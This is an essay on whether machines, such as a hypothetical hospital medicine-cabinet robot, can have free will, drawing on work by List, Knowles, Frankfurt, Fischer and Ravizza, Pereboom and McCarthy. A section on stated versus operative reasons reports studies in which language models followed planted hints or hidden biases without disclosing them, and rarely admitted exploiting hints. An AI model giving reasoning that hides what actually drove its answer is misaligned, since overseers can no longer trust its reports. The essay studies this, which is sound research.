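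The dispute is about whether this is the ability that freedom requires. Suppose a hospital server would erase the robot's keypad routine the moment its planner picked 417. The simple conditional "if the planner picked 417, the robot would enter it" is then false, because the routine would be gone. Sekatskaya and Schurz adapt a definition of Lewis's, under which we ask what would happen if the robot kept the property underlying the ability, in this case the keypad routine. By that definition, the robot is still able to enter 417. That seems right for its skills, but hospital staff would reasonably say that the robot can't open the cabinet while the server is set to erase the routine.

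Sekatskaya and Schurz think compatibilists should reject step 4 or step 6 instead of Beta. A compatibilist who rejects step 4 claims that if the robot had entered 417, the distant past would have been different. This doesn't mean that pressing keys changes the past. Similarly, if I were dancing on the French Riviera now, I would be richer than I am, but going there to dance wouldn't make me rich.

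Lewis's reply concerns the laws. On his local-miracle reading of conditionals, if the robot had entered 417, our laws would have failed slightly just beforehand, perhaps at a single transistor. The robot is therefore able to do something such that, if it did it, a law would have been broken. Being able to break a law is a much stronger ability, because the robot's action would itself have to violate a law or cause a violation. The transistor switches before the robot presses any keys, so pressing them doesn't cause it to switch. Lewis thinks that the consequence argument commits compatibilists only to the weaker ability, which seems absurd because we confuse it with the stronger one.

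Which step fails depends on what it means to have a choice about p. If it means being able to cause p to be false, steps 4 and 6 are true, but step 7 doesn't follow. If it means being able to do something such that p would then be false, the repaired inference holds, but compatibilists can deny step 4 or step 6. So the argument doesn't refute compatibilism, though incompatibilists can fairly object that even Lewis's weaker ability is hard to believe in. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we naturally think that we can do only what requires no difference in the past or the laws. Compatibilists reply that we think of the past as fixed because causes come before their effects, and that this holds whether or not determinism is true.

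### Four physical states

Christian List, co-author of the theory of reason-based choice, thinks the conditional analysis is too weak to give the agent alternatives. List (2023) criticises the version in *Mechanical Choices*, by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, which says that the agent would have acted otherwise if it had chosen to, and would have chosen to if it had wanted to badly enough. List objects that both conditionals can be true even if the agent could not have acted, chosen or wanted otherwise, because the nearest worlds where it wanted something else might have had a different Big Bang.

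List wants alternatives that are really open and thinks physical determinism allows them. On his view, whether a system is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it. Molecules in the atmosphere may follow deterministic laws even though, at the level of weather, a higher temperature only makes a thunderstorm more likely. Similarly, many physical states can realise one psychological state. An act is agentially possible if it is compatible with both the agent's psychological state and the large-scale facts about its surroundings.

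Suppose a robot can be in four physical states, which realise two psychological states, M and N.

| Physical state | Psychological state | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | M | Asks the nurse |
| p₂ | M | Enters 417 |
| p₃ | N | Does nothing |
| p₄ | N | Does nothing |

Each physical state has exactly one future, so the physics is deterministic. But M leads to asking the nurse if p₁ realises it and to entering 417 if p₂ does. If f(p) is the act that follows from physical state p, the agentially possible acts in a psychological state m are

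{f(p) : p realises m}.

For M, this set contains asking the nurse and entering 417. For N, it contains only doing nothing, even though N also has several physical realisations. An agent has alternatives only if its physical realisations lead to different acts.

If determinism is true, p₁ and p₂ must have had different physical pasts, since the same past would have led to the same present. List therefore avoids the consequence argument by not holding H fixed in full physical detail when he asks what an agent can do.

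List argues that these alternatives are real because the sciences of human behaviour can't do without them. To explain why someone kept an appointment, we assume she could have stayed away and ask why she didn't. He thinks we should accept whatever is indispensable to our best explanations and consistent with the rest of science. The four-state example shows that agential alternatives are consistent with deterministic physics.

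### Ignorance, luck and the actual physical state

Critics object that the alternatives in M exist only because the description leaves something out. On this view, "the robot could do either" just means that someone who knows only M can't tell what it will do. List replies that it would be arbitrary to judge by physics alone whether a system is deterministic. We don't think DNA or institutions are less real than electrons just because they belong to a higher level, and each science has its own notion of possibility.

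This seems a good answer to the charge of ignorance. The acts possible in M depend on which physical states realise M and what those states lead to, not on what anyone knows. An observer who knew that the robot was in p₁ would still agree that M can lead to either act.

It is less convincing against the objection that the robot is actually in p₁, which leads only to asking the nurse. The robot has no choice about whether p₁ or p₂ realises M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the agent has no power over the laws connecting its physical states to its psychological ones. Also, if the same state of mind can lead to either stealing or not stealing, which one the agent does seems to be a matter of luck.

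In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats free will as belonging to the level of agents, not physics. He wouldn't accept p₁ as what to hold fixed, and he doesn't require a free AI system's algorithms to be indeterministic. As for luck, he holds that a theory of behaviour can pick out one option as rational while the others remain possible, and he makes control over one's actions a separate condition for free will. These answers show that agential possibility is coherent, but not that it is the kind of possibility that matters for freedom.

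List's view is also difficult to apply to a robot with SDFW. If the cabinet robot's psychological state includes its scores of 8 and 5, and its planner works properly, then the robot will ask the nurse whichever physical state realises that psychological state. McCarthy's formula 2 is deterministic at the level of preferences as well as transistors. For the robot to have agential alternatives, we would have to describe its psychology more coarsely, for example by leaving out the exact scores.

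### Leaving a gap for the agent's preferences

Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, agrees with List that freedom requires alternatives in a sense that determinism allows, but disagrees about which facts to hold fixed when deciding what is possible. Incompatibilists use "all-in" possibility, which holds fixed the laws and every detail of the past. Knowles argues that this kind of possibility is no more real than others. If holding more facts fixed always made a possibility more real, we could hold the future fixed too, and then only what actually happens would be possible. He grants that the agent's situation matters, so compatibilists need a good reason for leaving out any part of it.

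Knowles doesn't find that reason in List. An explanation of behaviour sometimes needs microscopic facts. Whether someone can bend a piece of metal with his teeth, for instance, depends on the metal's microscopic structure. We also leave out some large-scale facts when we work out someone's options. To predict which ice cream Freddy will buy, we start with the flavours on the van and then use his tastes to work out which one he will pick. If we had already used his tastes to draw up the list of options, they wouldn't help us predict his choice from it. List's view also implies that discovering that psychology has deterministic laws would be a disaster for the behavioural sciences, whereas Knowles expects that researchers would try to find out what the laws were.

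Knowles proposes "gap-agential" possibility. We hold fixed everything outside the agent's will, in microscopic detail, and leave a gap where the agent's desires, values, character and intentions would be. Strength and skill at arithmetic count as outside the will. An act is possible if it is compatible with everything held fixed.

This fits SDFW very well. McCarthy's axioms about Result supply the options without mentioning preferences, and Prefers then selects one. This also resembles the cut at McCarthy and Hayes's "organ of will". The cabinet robot can enter 417 in this sense, because its arm, the keypad and its memory of the code all allow it, and only its preferences prevent it.

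It also suits an example of Daniel Dennett's that List discusses. Martin Luther is supposed to have told the church that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism. List thinks that Luther did have a choice but wasn't prepared to abandon his values. That is easier to accept if we leave his values out when we work out what his options were.

Knowles's moral argument is about excuses. "Anyone would have done the same in those circumstances" is a good excuse if the circumstances are external, because the act then reveals nothing about the agent. But "Anyone exactly like me would have done the same" is not an excuse. So the kind of possibility that matters for excuses seems not to take the agent's own character into account.

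An incompatibilist can object that, under determinism, the distant past is outside the agent's will and yet determines everything the agent wills, so there can be no gap. Knowles answers that we should hold less of the distant past fixed, for the same reason that we don't hold the agent's preferences fixed. This is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that any action we can take must continue the actual past. Knowles has a good case that his notion of possibility is the one we use in deliberating and making excuses, but incompatibilists can still say that freedom requires more.

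The accounts differ on whether the robot can enter 417. The table compares the ordinary robot, which scores asking the nurse higher, with a robot whose keypad routine the server would erase.

| Account of "can" | What it rejects in the consequence argument | Ordinary robot | Robot with the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-in possibility | Nothing | No | No |
| Conditional analysis | Beta | Yes | No |
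| Disposition, as in Sekatskaya and Schurz | Step 4 or step 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Agential possibility (List) | Holding the past fixed in physical detail | Only if its psychological state leaves out the exact scores | No |
| Gap-agential possibility (Knowles) | Holding fixed a past that settles the agent's preferences | Yes | No |

Knowles's account still has to separate the agent's will from everything else. If a hypnotist makes someone not want to go for a walk, it may be true that she would go if she wanted to, but she isn't free to go. Knowles counts the implanted desire as external, and he treats an addict's craving the same way if it hides what the person is really like. He admits he has no account of when a desire really belongs to someone. One could say that a robot's original scores are its own and that a hacker's changes to them are not, although people wrote both.

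Knowles doesn't claim that having such alternatives is enough for free will. Suppose a chemical reaction in outer space has a fifty-fifty chance of going either way. Nothing outside my will settles which way it goes, so both outcomes are possible for me in his sense, but I have no control over the reaction.

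## Building in control and responsiveness to reasons

Knowles's agent has two open alternatives but no control over which of them comes about. Some compatibilists think that freedom requires control, and that an agent can have control without any alternatives. On their view, a deterministic robot might act freely even if the consequence argument succeeds.

### The intervener who never acts

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example, Jones has resolved to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith shot, and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into doing it if he shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers and shoots Smith for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could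 not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black's plan. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* suggests picturing the plan as a device in Jones's brain that never goes off.

The robot with the hospital server is in nearly this position, since its planner doesn't pick 417 and the server stays idle. It's hard to see how an idle server could reduce the robot's control over asking the nurse.

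Compatibilists disagree about whether Frankfurt has helped them. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but calls his strategy a bad one. Compatibilists who explain abilities as dispositions say that Jones could have refrained, because whatever underlies that ability was intact. Incompatibilists such as Robert Kane and David Widerker ask how Black can tell what Jones is going to do. If Black relies on an early sign that guarantees Jones's decision, something has already determined the decision, and an incompatibilist won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Alfred Mele and David Robb have tried to construct cases that don't depend on a sign, and the debate continues.

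Even if Frankfurt is right, his example doesn't show that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility. Black never intervenes in the example, but in a deterministic world the past and the laws of nature actually produce the act.

### Wanting the will one has

In 1971 Frankfurt proposed an account of free will that doesn't mention alternatives. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's desires. An agent's will is the first-order desire that moves it to act. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. For example, a psychotherapist has a second-order desire but no second-order volition if she wants to feel a craving for narcotics, to understand a patient, but doesn't want to act on it.

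Frankfurt compares two addicts who crave a drug and take it. One wants some other desire to move him, so he does not act of his own free will. The other is glad that the craving moves him, so he acts of his own free will, although his addiction leaves him no alternative. Frankfurt calls an agent with no second-order volitions a wanton. The cabinet robot, as described so far, is a wanton, however well it compares its options.

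A builder could add what is missing with a small data structure:

- D, a list of first-order desires with strengths, such as relieving the patient and keeping the standing rule;
- w, the desire in D that produces the act;
- V, the desires that the robot wants to act on.

The robot acts of its own free will if w is in V. But one line of code that copies w into V after every decision would satisfy this condition. The robot would then endorse whatever it did, and V would have no effect.

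Frankfurt answers that a person exercises freedom of the will "in securing the conformity of his will to his second-order volitions" (quoted in Pomona College's course notes). A match that arises by chance isn't enough. Frankfurt therefore says even the willing addict's will isn't free, because he would act on his craving whether he liked it or not. So V has to influence which desire the program acts on. If V contains only "keep the rule" and the program is about to act on the desire to relieve the patient, it must weaken that desire.

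Two objections remain. Gary Watson pointed out that people can feel alienated from their second-order desires too. Storing preferences in a second table doesn't make them any more the robot's own, and adding a third table would raise the same problem. The other objection is that the account ignores where the match came from. If the drug itself has made the addict willing, or a hacker has edited both D and V, the account still counts the agent as acting of its own free will.

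Susan Wolf thinks free will is the ability to act in accordance with what is actually true and good, so it depends on more than the agent's psychology. This leads her to the unusual view that an agent can deserve praise for doing the right thing even if it couldn't help doing it, but doesn't deserve blame for doing wrong if it couldn't have done the right thing.

### The mechanism behind the act

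John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also connect freedom with reasons. An agent is reasons-responsive if it can recognise reasons and would act differently if the reasons were different. This seems to conflict with Frankfurt's example, because Jones would shoot Smith whatever reasons he had.

The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the solution with an example in which the musician Frank Zappa is playing the banjo. He would gladly switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked him to, but a demon, Jerry Garcia, is standing by to make him keep playing the banjo. To find out whether Zappa is playing freely, we look at the mechanism that actually produces his playing, which is his ordinary deliberation. We then consider what that mechanism would do if the demon were absent and Hendrix made his request. It would make Zappa pick up the guitar. Fischer calls this kind of control "guidance control" and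 distinguishes it from "regulative control", which requires the power to do otherwise.

Fischer and Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998) sets three requirements for guidance control.

- The mechanism must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, and some of these must be moral reasons. A robot that treats double the maximum dose as a reason to stop but sees no problem with ten times the maximum doesn't have such a pattern.
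- It must react to at least some sufficient reasons to do otherwise. One possible case is enough.
- It must be the agent's own. Agents make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as the source of its effects and as fair targets of praise and blame, on the basis of evidence.

The requirement about reacting is deliberately weak, because people who know better and act badly are still responsible. Mele thinks it is too weak. He describes an agoraphobic who would leave the house only if it were on fire. The man would react to that one reason, but we'd hardly say he stays in freely when he misses his daughter's wedding. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that the fire gives him extra energy, so a different mechanism would be operating. That may be right, but then we need a principled way to tell mechanisms apart, and Fischer and Ravizza don't offer a general one.

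The ownership requirement is harder for a machine to meet. If a programmer typed "my choices have effects on the ward" into the robot's memory, the robot wouldn't hold that view on the basis of evidence. It could learn this from its own logs instead, but it is much less clear what evidence would lead it to conclude that it is a fair target of blame.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that weak responsiveness is enough for artificial agents as well as people, and that current language models arguably already show some of it. It adds that responding to reasons doesn't depend on taking the initiative, since a model can analyse reasons at length without initiating anything.

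### Testing the robot

A builder can turn the requirements about recognising and reacting to reasons into a test. Normally the robot asks an unauthorised nurse whether she has authorisation. We keep the same planner, switch off the server, and introduce sufficient reasons to do something else, one at a time. All the results below are invented.

| New fact | What the robot should do | Recognises the reason | Acts on it |
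|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse shows authorisation | Open the cabinet | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor authorises her by phone | Open the cabinet | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor confirms an emergency | Open the cabinet | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse withdraws the request | Do nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Order is for 2 times the maximum dose | Alert the pharmacy | Yes | Yes |
| Order is for 10 times the maximum dose | Alert the pharmacy | No | No |
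| Patient is allergic to the drug | Alert the pharmacy | Yes | No |
| Fire alarm sounds | Leave the ward | Yes | No |
| Another patient collapses | Fetch help | Yes | No |
| Nurse cannot hear the robot | Find someone else | No | No |

The robot recognises 8 of the 10 reasons (80%) and acts on 5 of those 8 (62.5%), or half of all the reasons. The test also needs control cases, such as a nurse in a different uniform, where the robot's response should not change. Without them, a robot that reacted to everything would get a perfect score.

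The robot is reactive enough by Fischer and Ravizza's standard, which requires only one success. But its pattern of recognition is unintelligible at one point, despite a high overall rate of recognition, because it recognises a doubled dose as a reason and misses a tenfold one. An engineer might find that the program stores the multiple as a single digit and reads 10 as 0.

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of cases. If we added ten variants of the authorised nurse and the robot handled them all, it would recognise 90% of the reasons and act on 83% of those, even though the robot had not improved. The result also depends on where one mechanism ends and another begins. If a separate emergency program opens the cabinet in the third row, that success is not evidence about the planner.

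### Control as making a difference

List's account of free will includes a condition of causal control, which he takes from work with Peter Menzies. An agent controls an action if its intention is the difference-making cause of that action. According to List, two conditionals must be true:

1. Without the intention, the agent would not perform the action.
2. With the intention, in other similar circumstances, the agent would perform the action.

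If the robot's planner had not picked asking the nurse, the robot would not have asked. If the planner had picked asking while the nurse stood a metre further away, the robot would still have asked. The intention therefore meets both conditions. The exact state of the robot's transistors fails the first, because the robot would have asked even if one irrelevant transistor had been in a different state. This answers the objection that the hardware does everything, leaving the intention no role.

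Researchers can look for something similar inside a language model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) places a model in a text-based grid world where the best moves are known. It separates the model's belief about the world, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that turns these into an action. It also tests whether the information in the model causally influences the move.

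Difference-making is not enough for freedom. The unwilling addict isn't free, even though he takes the drug because he forms the intention to take it and wouldn't have taken it otherwise. Requiring difference-making also conflicts with some Frankfurt cases. Suppose a backup program would ask the nurse whenever the planner failed to. The robot would then have asked her even without the intention, so condition 1 is false, although the planner alone caused the request. An engineer would have to switch off the backup before testing, just as Fischer removes the demon. List can accept that condition 1 fails here more easily than Fischer can, since List already thinks free will requires alternatives.

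### Whether stated reasons are the operative ones

If the robot runs Horty's logic, a builder can easily fill in the column for recognised reasons by checking which defaults it triggers. If the planner is a language model, the builder can instead read the reasons it writes down, but this works only if those reasons are the ones that determine its choices.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When the researchers trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting the hints, the models mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

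Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models. Young gave each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the hint:

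- 35.5% when the hint said the model had given that answer before;
- 53.9% when it cited a Stanford professor;
- 79.4% when it claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints here, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes this partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counted as acknowledgment. Another method of classifying the same reasoning gave 82.6% overall. The percentages therefore depend on how the test is designed and scored, as well as on the model. But in every version of the test, models often failed to mention a hint that had changed their answer.

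In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the private reasoning contained acknowledgements, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young describes this as suppression, though a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, anyone who reads only the answer is misled.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them, by asking models logically opposed questions and finding cases where they justified contradictory answers. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied decisions closer to a hospital's. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications, with each pair meant to differ in only one feature. They counted a feature as an unstated influence if changing it shifted decisions significantly and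 the models cited it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion, or about 92 extra approvals over 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Other unstated influences, including gender and a formal writing style, shifted decisions by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. These effects are small, so the stated financial reasons may still have settled most applications. Some rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended feature. Still, the method suits our robot because we can find the operative reasons by varying them before we read what the model wrote.

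There is some evidence on the other side. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that such reasoning can be necessary but note that it may be incomplete. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which changes to a text would change their decision, and larger models were right more often. Guiding the models with a rationale made their explanations look more human but also made them less faithful. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models were trained to predict their own behaviour, and as that behaviour changed, their predictions matched it more closely than the training labels did.

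A machine's report about itself may also be accurate by coincidence. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trains a model to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with different hidden preferences, and recovers those preferences from the model's choices. It then asks whether the model's descriptions of its preferences come from the same internal cause as the choices. A robot could fail this test if a programmer had copied one list of priorities into both its planner and the module that writes its explanations. The explanations would be true at first, but would become false if someone changed only the planner's copy.

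People don't reliably report the reasons for their choices either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between photographs of faces and researchers secretly switched the pictures. Many participants didn't notice, and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. So we can't fill in the table by asking the agent, though an inaccurate explanation doesn't show that the agent fails to respond to reasons.

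### Agents designed to choose as they do

Even if the robot passes every test so far, a critic can still say that it acts as it does because somebody made it that way. Pereboom turned this objection into an argument against compatibilism in general. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons and satisfies the leading compatibilist conditions. He wants the will he has, and he would have refrained given certain other reasons.

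| Case | What shapes Plum's reasoning | A counterpart for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists manipulate it from moment to moment | An operator adjusts its scores as it deliberates |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | An engineer sets its scores before delivery |
| 3 | His household and community trained him strictly | A trainer rewards it until it has learned the scores |
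| 4 | Ordinary deterministic causes | It learns on the ward and nobody steers the result |

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, and that Plum therefore isn't responsible in case 4 either.

Mele's zygote argument uses a single case. The goddess Diana, who lives in a deterministic world, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which zygote would grow into someone who would bring it about, and creates that zygote. It becomes Ernie, who thirty years later deliberates sensibly, satisfies every compatibilist condition for acting freely, and does what Diana planned. If Ernie isn't free, and his origin doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary one in a deterministic world, then nobody in such a world is free. Mele presents the argument without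 fully endorsing it.

Diana and the neuroscientists are fictions in the human case, but robots normally come into existence in something like the way described in case 2 or 3. A compatibilist who says that people are free because nobody designed them has therefore given up the claim that robots can be free. None of our tests can distinguish the four cases, since Plum's table of recognised reasons could be exactly the same in all of them.

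One kind of reply is that manipulation differs in a relevant way from ordinary causes. Fischer and Ravizza can say that a mechanism someone has just implanted isn't the agent's own. This works well for the hacker who changes the robot's scores overnight, because the robot had different scores before. It works badly for Diana, because Ernie had no earlier values for her to override, and he grew up and took responsibility for himself like anyone else. A newly built robot also has no earlier self, although, unlike Ernie, it may not have taken responsibility for anything.

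Others say the difference is that another agent has a plan. Pereboom replies that we could replace the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by chance, and Plum would be no more responsible. The idea still has some merit, because most engineers are unlike Diana. The engineer who set the robot's scores, for example, didn't foresee this nurse or this request. But if being designed takes away freedom, it's unclear why the designer's failure to foresee the details should restore it.

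Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, relies on history in a different way. In Søvik's theory, an agent starts without free will. It makes choices and stores the results as good or bad memories, which influence its later choices. A self gradually forms and becomes a cause of its own development, so freedom comes in degrees, and a robot could acquire some. But Søvik thinks this self is the source of a choice only if the world is indeterministic. A compatibilist could adopt the idea of gradual learning without requiring indeterminism, but Pereboom's case 3 shows that learning alone won't satisfy the critic.

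Michael McKenna prefers to accept that if Plum really meets all the conditions, he is free and responsible. McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. It isn't obvious that an ordinary person whose actions are causally determined lacks responsibility, so if there is no relevant difference between the cases, it isn't obvious that Plum lacks it in case 1 either. This seems the most promising reply for a defender of free machines, since it doesn't depend on a feature that built agents lack. But it means that a robot might count as acting freely even if an operator controlled every step of its reasoning, which many people will find impossible to believe.

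### Purposes imposed from outside

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) distinguishes machines from organisms in a way that doesn't depend on determinism. He accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he argues that these purposes currently come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He thinks this is true even of AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't want, so a robot wouldn't acquire a purpose of its own by defying the hospital.

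*A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly distinguishes organisms from conventional machines. An organism's own organisation generates its standards of success, while somebody else sets a conventional machine's goals, repairs it and interprets its states. The cabinet robot is such a machine. If nobody recharged it or cared whether patients got their drugs, nothing in the robot would make that a failure.

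*Against Coercion* asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons couldn't respond to its own. Shea could answer that the system must first have reasons of its own, and that skill in weighing reasons doesn't supply them. But neither Frankfurt's conditions nor Fischer and Ravizza's require an agent's purposes to originate in the agent, in Shea's sense. A robot could want the will it has, respond to reasons and take responsibility for its planner even if every purpose it served came from the hospital. Anyone who uses Shea's distinction to argue against machine free will must also argue that freedom requires purposes of one's own.

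Shea thinks non-biological systems could also have such purposes, and he already sees tiny hints of them in AI. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) says that engineers who want AI agents will have to design or train them for consistency and unity of purpose. But he also thinks developers can choose how far to go. They could make AI systems increasingly powerful as tools and leave living things as the only source of purposes. A hospital that wants its medicine cabinet to stay shut may well prefer that option.

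## Judging whether a given system chooses freely

So far we have mostly designed the robot ourselves and known what was in it. A hospital that buys a robot has to judge a finished system, and the accounts of free choice differ on what the hospital should examine. McCarthy judges free choice by how the machine arrives at its action.

### Two programs that play the same moves

McCarthy ascribes free will to a tic-tac-toe program that compares the results of its moves, but not to a table that plays identically. Such a table is easy to make because fewer than 6,000 positions can arise in the game. A programmer could run the comparing program once for each position, store its answers and delete it. The table would list the move the program chose in each position, but not the results of the other moves the program compared.

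Ken Thompson built chess programs that use lookup tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces. A table for the whole game is infeasible, so McCarthy conjectured that any successful chess program must compare consequences. We can therefore learn something about a system's structure from the size of the task it performs.

Much of what people do fails the criterion too. People blink to protect their eyes without comparing outcomes. Someone who weighs the risk of a scratched eye before walking through bushes does compare them, and so exercises free will. McCarthy adds that people often practise an action to replace deliberate choice with an immediate response.

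### Six baffles

McCarthy also proposed an experiment to test whether apes compare consequences. An ape can push a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf to that side. The prize hits a baffle, which deflects it either to the ape or to a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus. With one baffle, the ape might learn which way to push for each setting, so we couldn't tell whether it had predicted anything.

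McCarthy therefore suggests six baffles with two settings each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The ape trains on 32 of them. If it then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, it can presumably mentally follow the prize from one baffle to the next. An ape that guessed would get all 32 right about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

Passing would show that the machine hadn't merely memorised the training cases. But a programmer could have given it a table of all 64 answers, so the tester has to know the machine's history. Adding baffles makes this kind of cheating harder, because 40 baffles have about 1.1 trillion combinations, while following the prize takes only 40 steps.

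The machine might also have found a shortcut. Suppose the ape sits on the left, and each baffle either leaves the prize on its side or sends it across. Then "push left if an even number of baffles are set to cross, otherwise push right" always works. A network that learned this rule could choose a push from the settings without representing where the prize would land if it pushed the other way. One could test for this by making the prize something to avoid. A machine that predicts where the prize will land can change its choice immediately, while one that has only the rule needs a new rule.

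McCarthy's other suggestion is to look inside the animal. He doubted that frogs compare consequences. But suppose one area of a frog's brain responds to the taste of a fly and becomes weakly active when the frog only sees one. If a frog that saw two flies activated the taste of each in turn and then consistently chose by taste, McCarthy would change his mind. This kind of experiment is much easier on a machine, because researchers can record and alter its internal states.

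### Whether the best explanation involves choice

List judges a system by a checklist of three conditions.

- Intentional agency: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are several things it could do, in the agential sense of "could".
- Causal control: its intentions make the difference to what it does.

To find out whether a system meets the conditions for free will, List asks what best explains its behaviour. We should ascribe free will to it only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. He takes this approach from Daniel Dennett, who sometimes treats the success of such explanations as what makes something an agent. List treats it only as evidence of agency, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

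A thermostat fails the test because a mechanical explanation of its behavior leaves nothing out and is simpler than saying that it believes the room is too cold and chooses to switch on the heating. List also denies that a chess computer has free will, since we can describe it as a function that takes each position to exactly one next position, without mentioning choice. McCarthy would say that the same computer has free will, because it compares the results of its moves.

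A choice can also be free on List's account but not on McCarthy's. List allows an agent's evaluation of its options to be fast and instinctive. Suppose an experienced nurse hands a surgeon the right instrument without considering any other. Her beliefs and goals best explain what she did, so List can count it as a free choice, but McCarthy can't because the nurse reacted directly to the situation.

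List's reason for excluding the chess computer seems weak. Nobody can write out every chess position, so to specify the function we have to mention the score that the program maximises. List admits in a footnote that someone might say this reintroduces the language of choice. His rule also makes the verdict depend on which explanations are practical. He says that a system might qualify if it were too complex to feasibly explain in any other way, but engineers might later find a simpler explanation. List can reply that only the evidence would have changed. Even so, McCarthy's question is the better starting point, because its answer doesn't depend on how well we understand the system.

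### A procedure

*Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires considering both its architecture and its behaviour. The following procedure combines McCarthy's question with List's.

1. Decide what the system is. A language-model agent might be the model alone, or the model together with its memory, its tools and the program that calls it. List ascribes free will to the whole running system, not to the computer underneath.
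2. Look for states that represent at least two actions and the result of each.
3. Alter one of the represented results and leave everything else alone. If we lower the cabinet robot's score for asking the nurse from 8 to 3, it should enter 417, which scores 5.
4. Find the simplest explanation that also predicts what the system does in new situations, and see whether it mentions goals, options and intentions.
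5. If the question is about responsibility, add tests of how the system responds to reasons and ask where its goals came from.

| System | Represents several options and their results? | Does altering a result alter the choice? | Best explained as choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Nothing to alter | No |
| Tic-tac-toe table | No, only one move per position | Nothing to alter | No |
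| Chess program | Yes | Yes | No, according to List |
| Language-model agent | Yes in its written plans, less clearly inside the model | Needs testing for each agent | Disputed |

The third step is there because a system can describe options that play no part in its choice. Suppose the tic-tac-toe table stores a sentence with each move, such as "I considered the corner, but the centre is stronger". A reader would think the table had compared the two moves, but it would make the same move if we rewrote the sentence.

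### What happens inside a language model

A language model has to compute its answers, because it couldn't store one for every possible prompt. If its vocabulary contains 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 pieces, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Disembodied creativity in generative AI* reports and doubts some critics' view that a model is a huge lookup table, and that view can't literally be true. But computing answers doesn't show that the model compares anything, because a short rule can also lead directly from a situation to an action, as the rule about even and odd baffles did.

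There is better evidence that models represent the world. List cites 2023 work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons that reliably encoded places and dates. They cautiously described these as basic ingredients of a world model. An agent needs such a model to predict the results of its actions, though it could have one without using it to choose.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result in *General agents contain world models*. It concerns agents that can reach a wide range of goals with many steps, in an environment they can fully observe. Anyone who knows what such an agent would do for each goal can work out approximately how its environment responds to its actions. Suppose we want to know how often an agent's arm drops vials. We ask it to lift 100 vials and either drop at most k or drop more than k, and its first action commits it to one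 of these outcomes. If it is good at reaching such goals, we can infer from its choice which outcome is more likely, and we can estimate the probability of a drop from the value of k at which its choice switches. The estimates are more accurate for agents that can handle longer goals and fail less often. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need a model of how its environment responds.

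The theorem shows that broad competence requires information about consequences. But the proof uses only what the agent would do, so it would apply equally to an enormous lookup table that gave the same responses. The theorem therefore can't establish whether an agent consults its information when it acts, as McCarthy's criterion requires.

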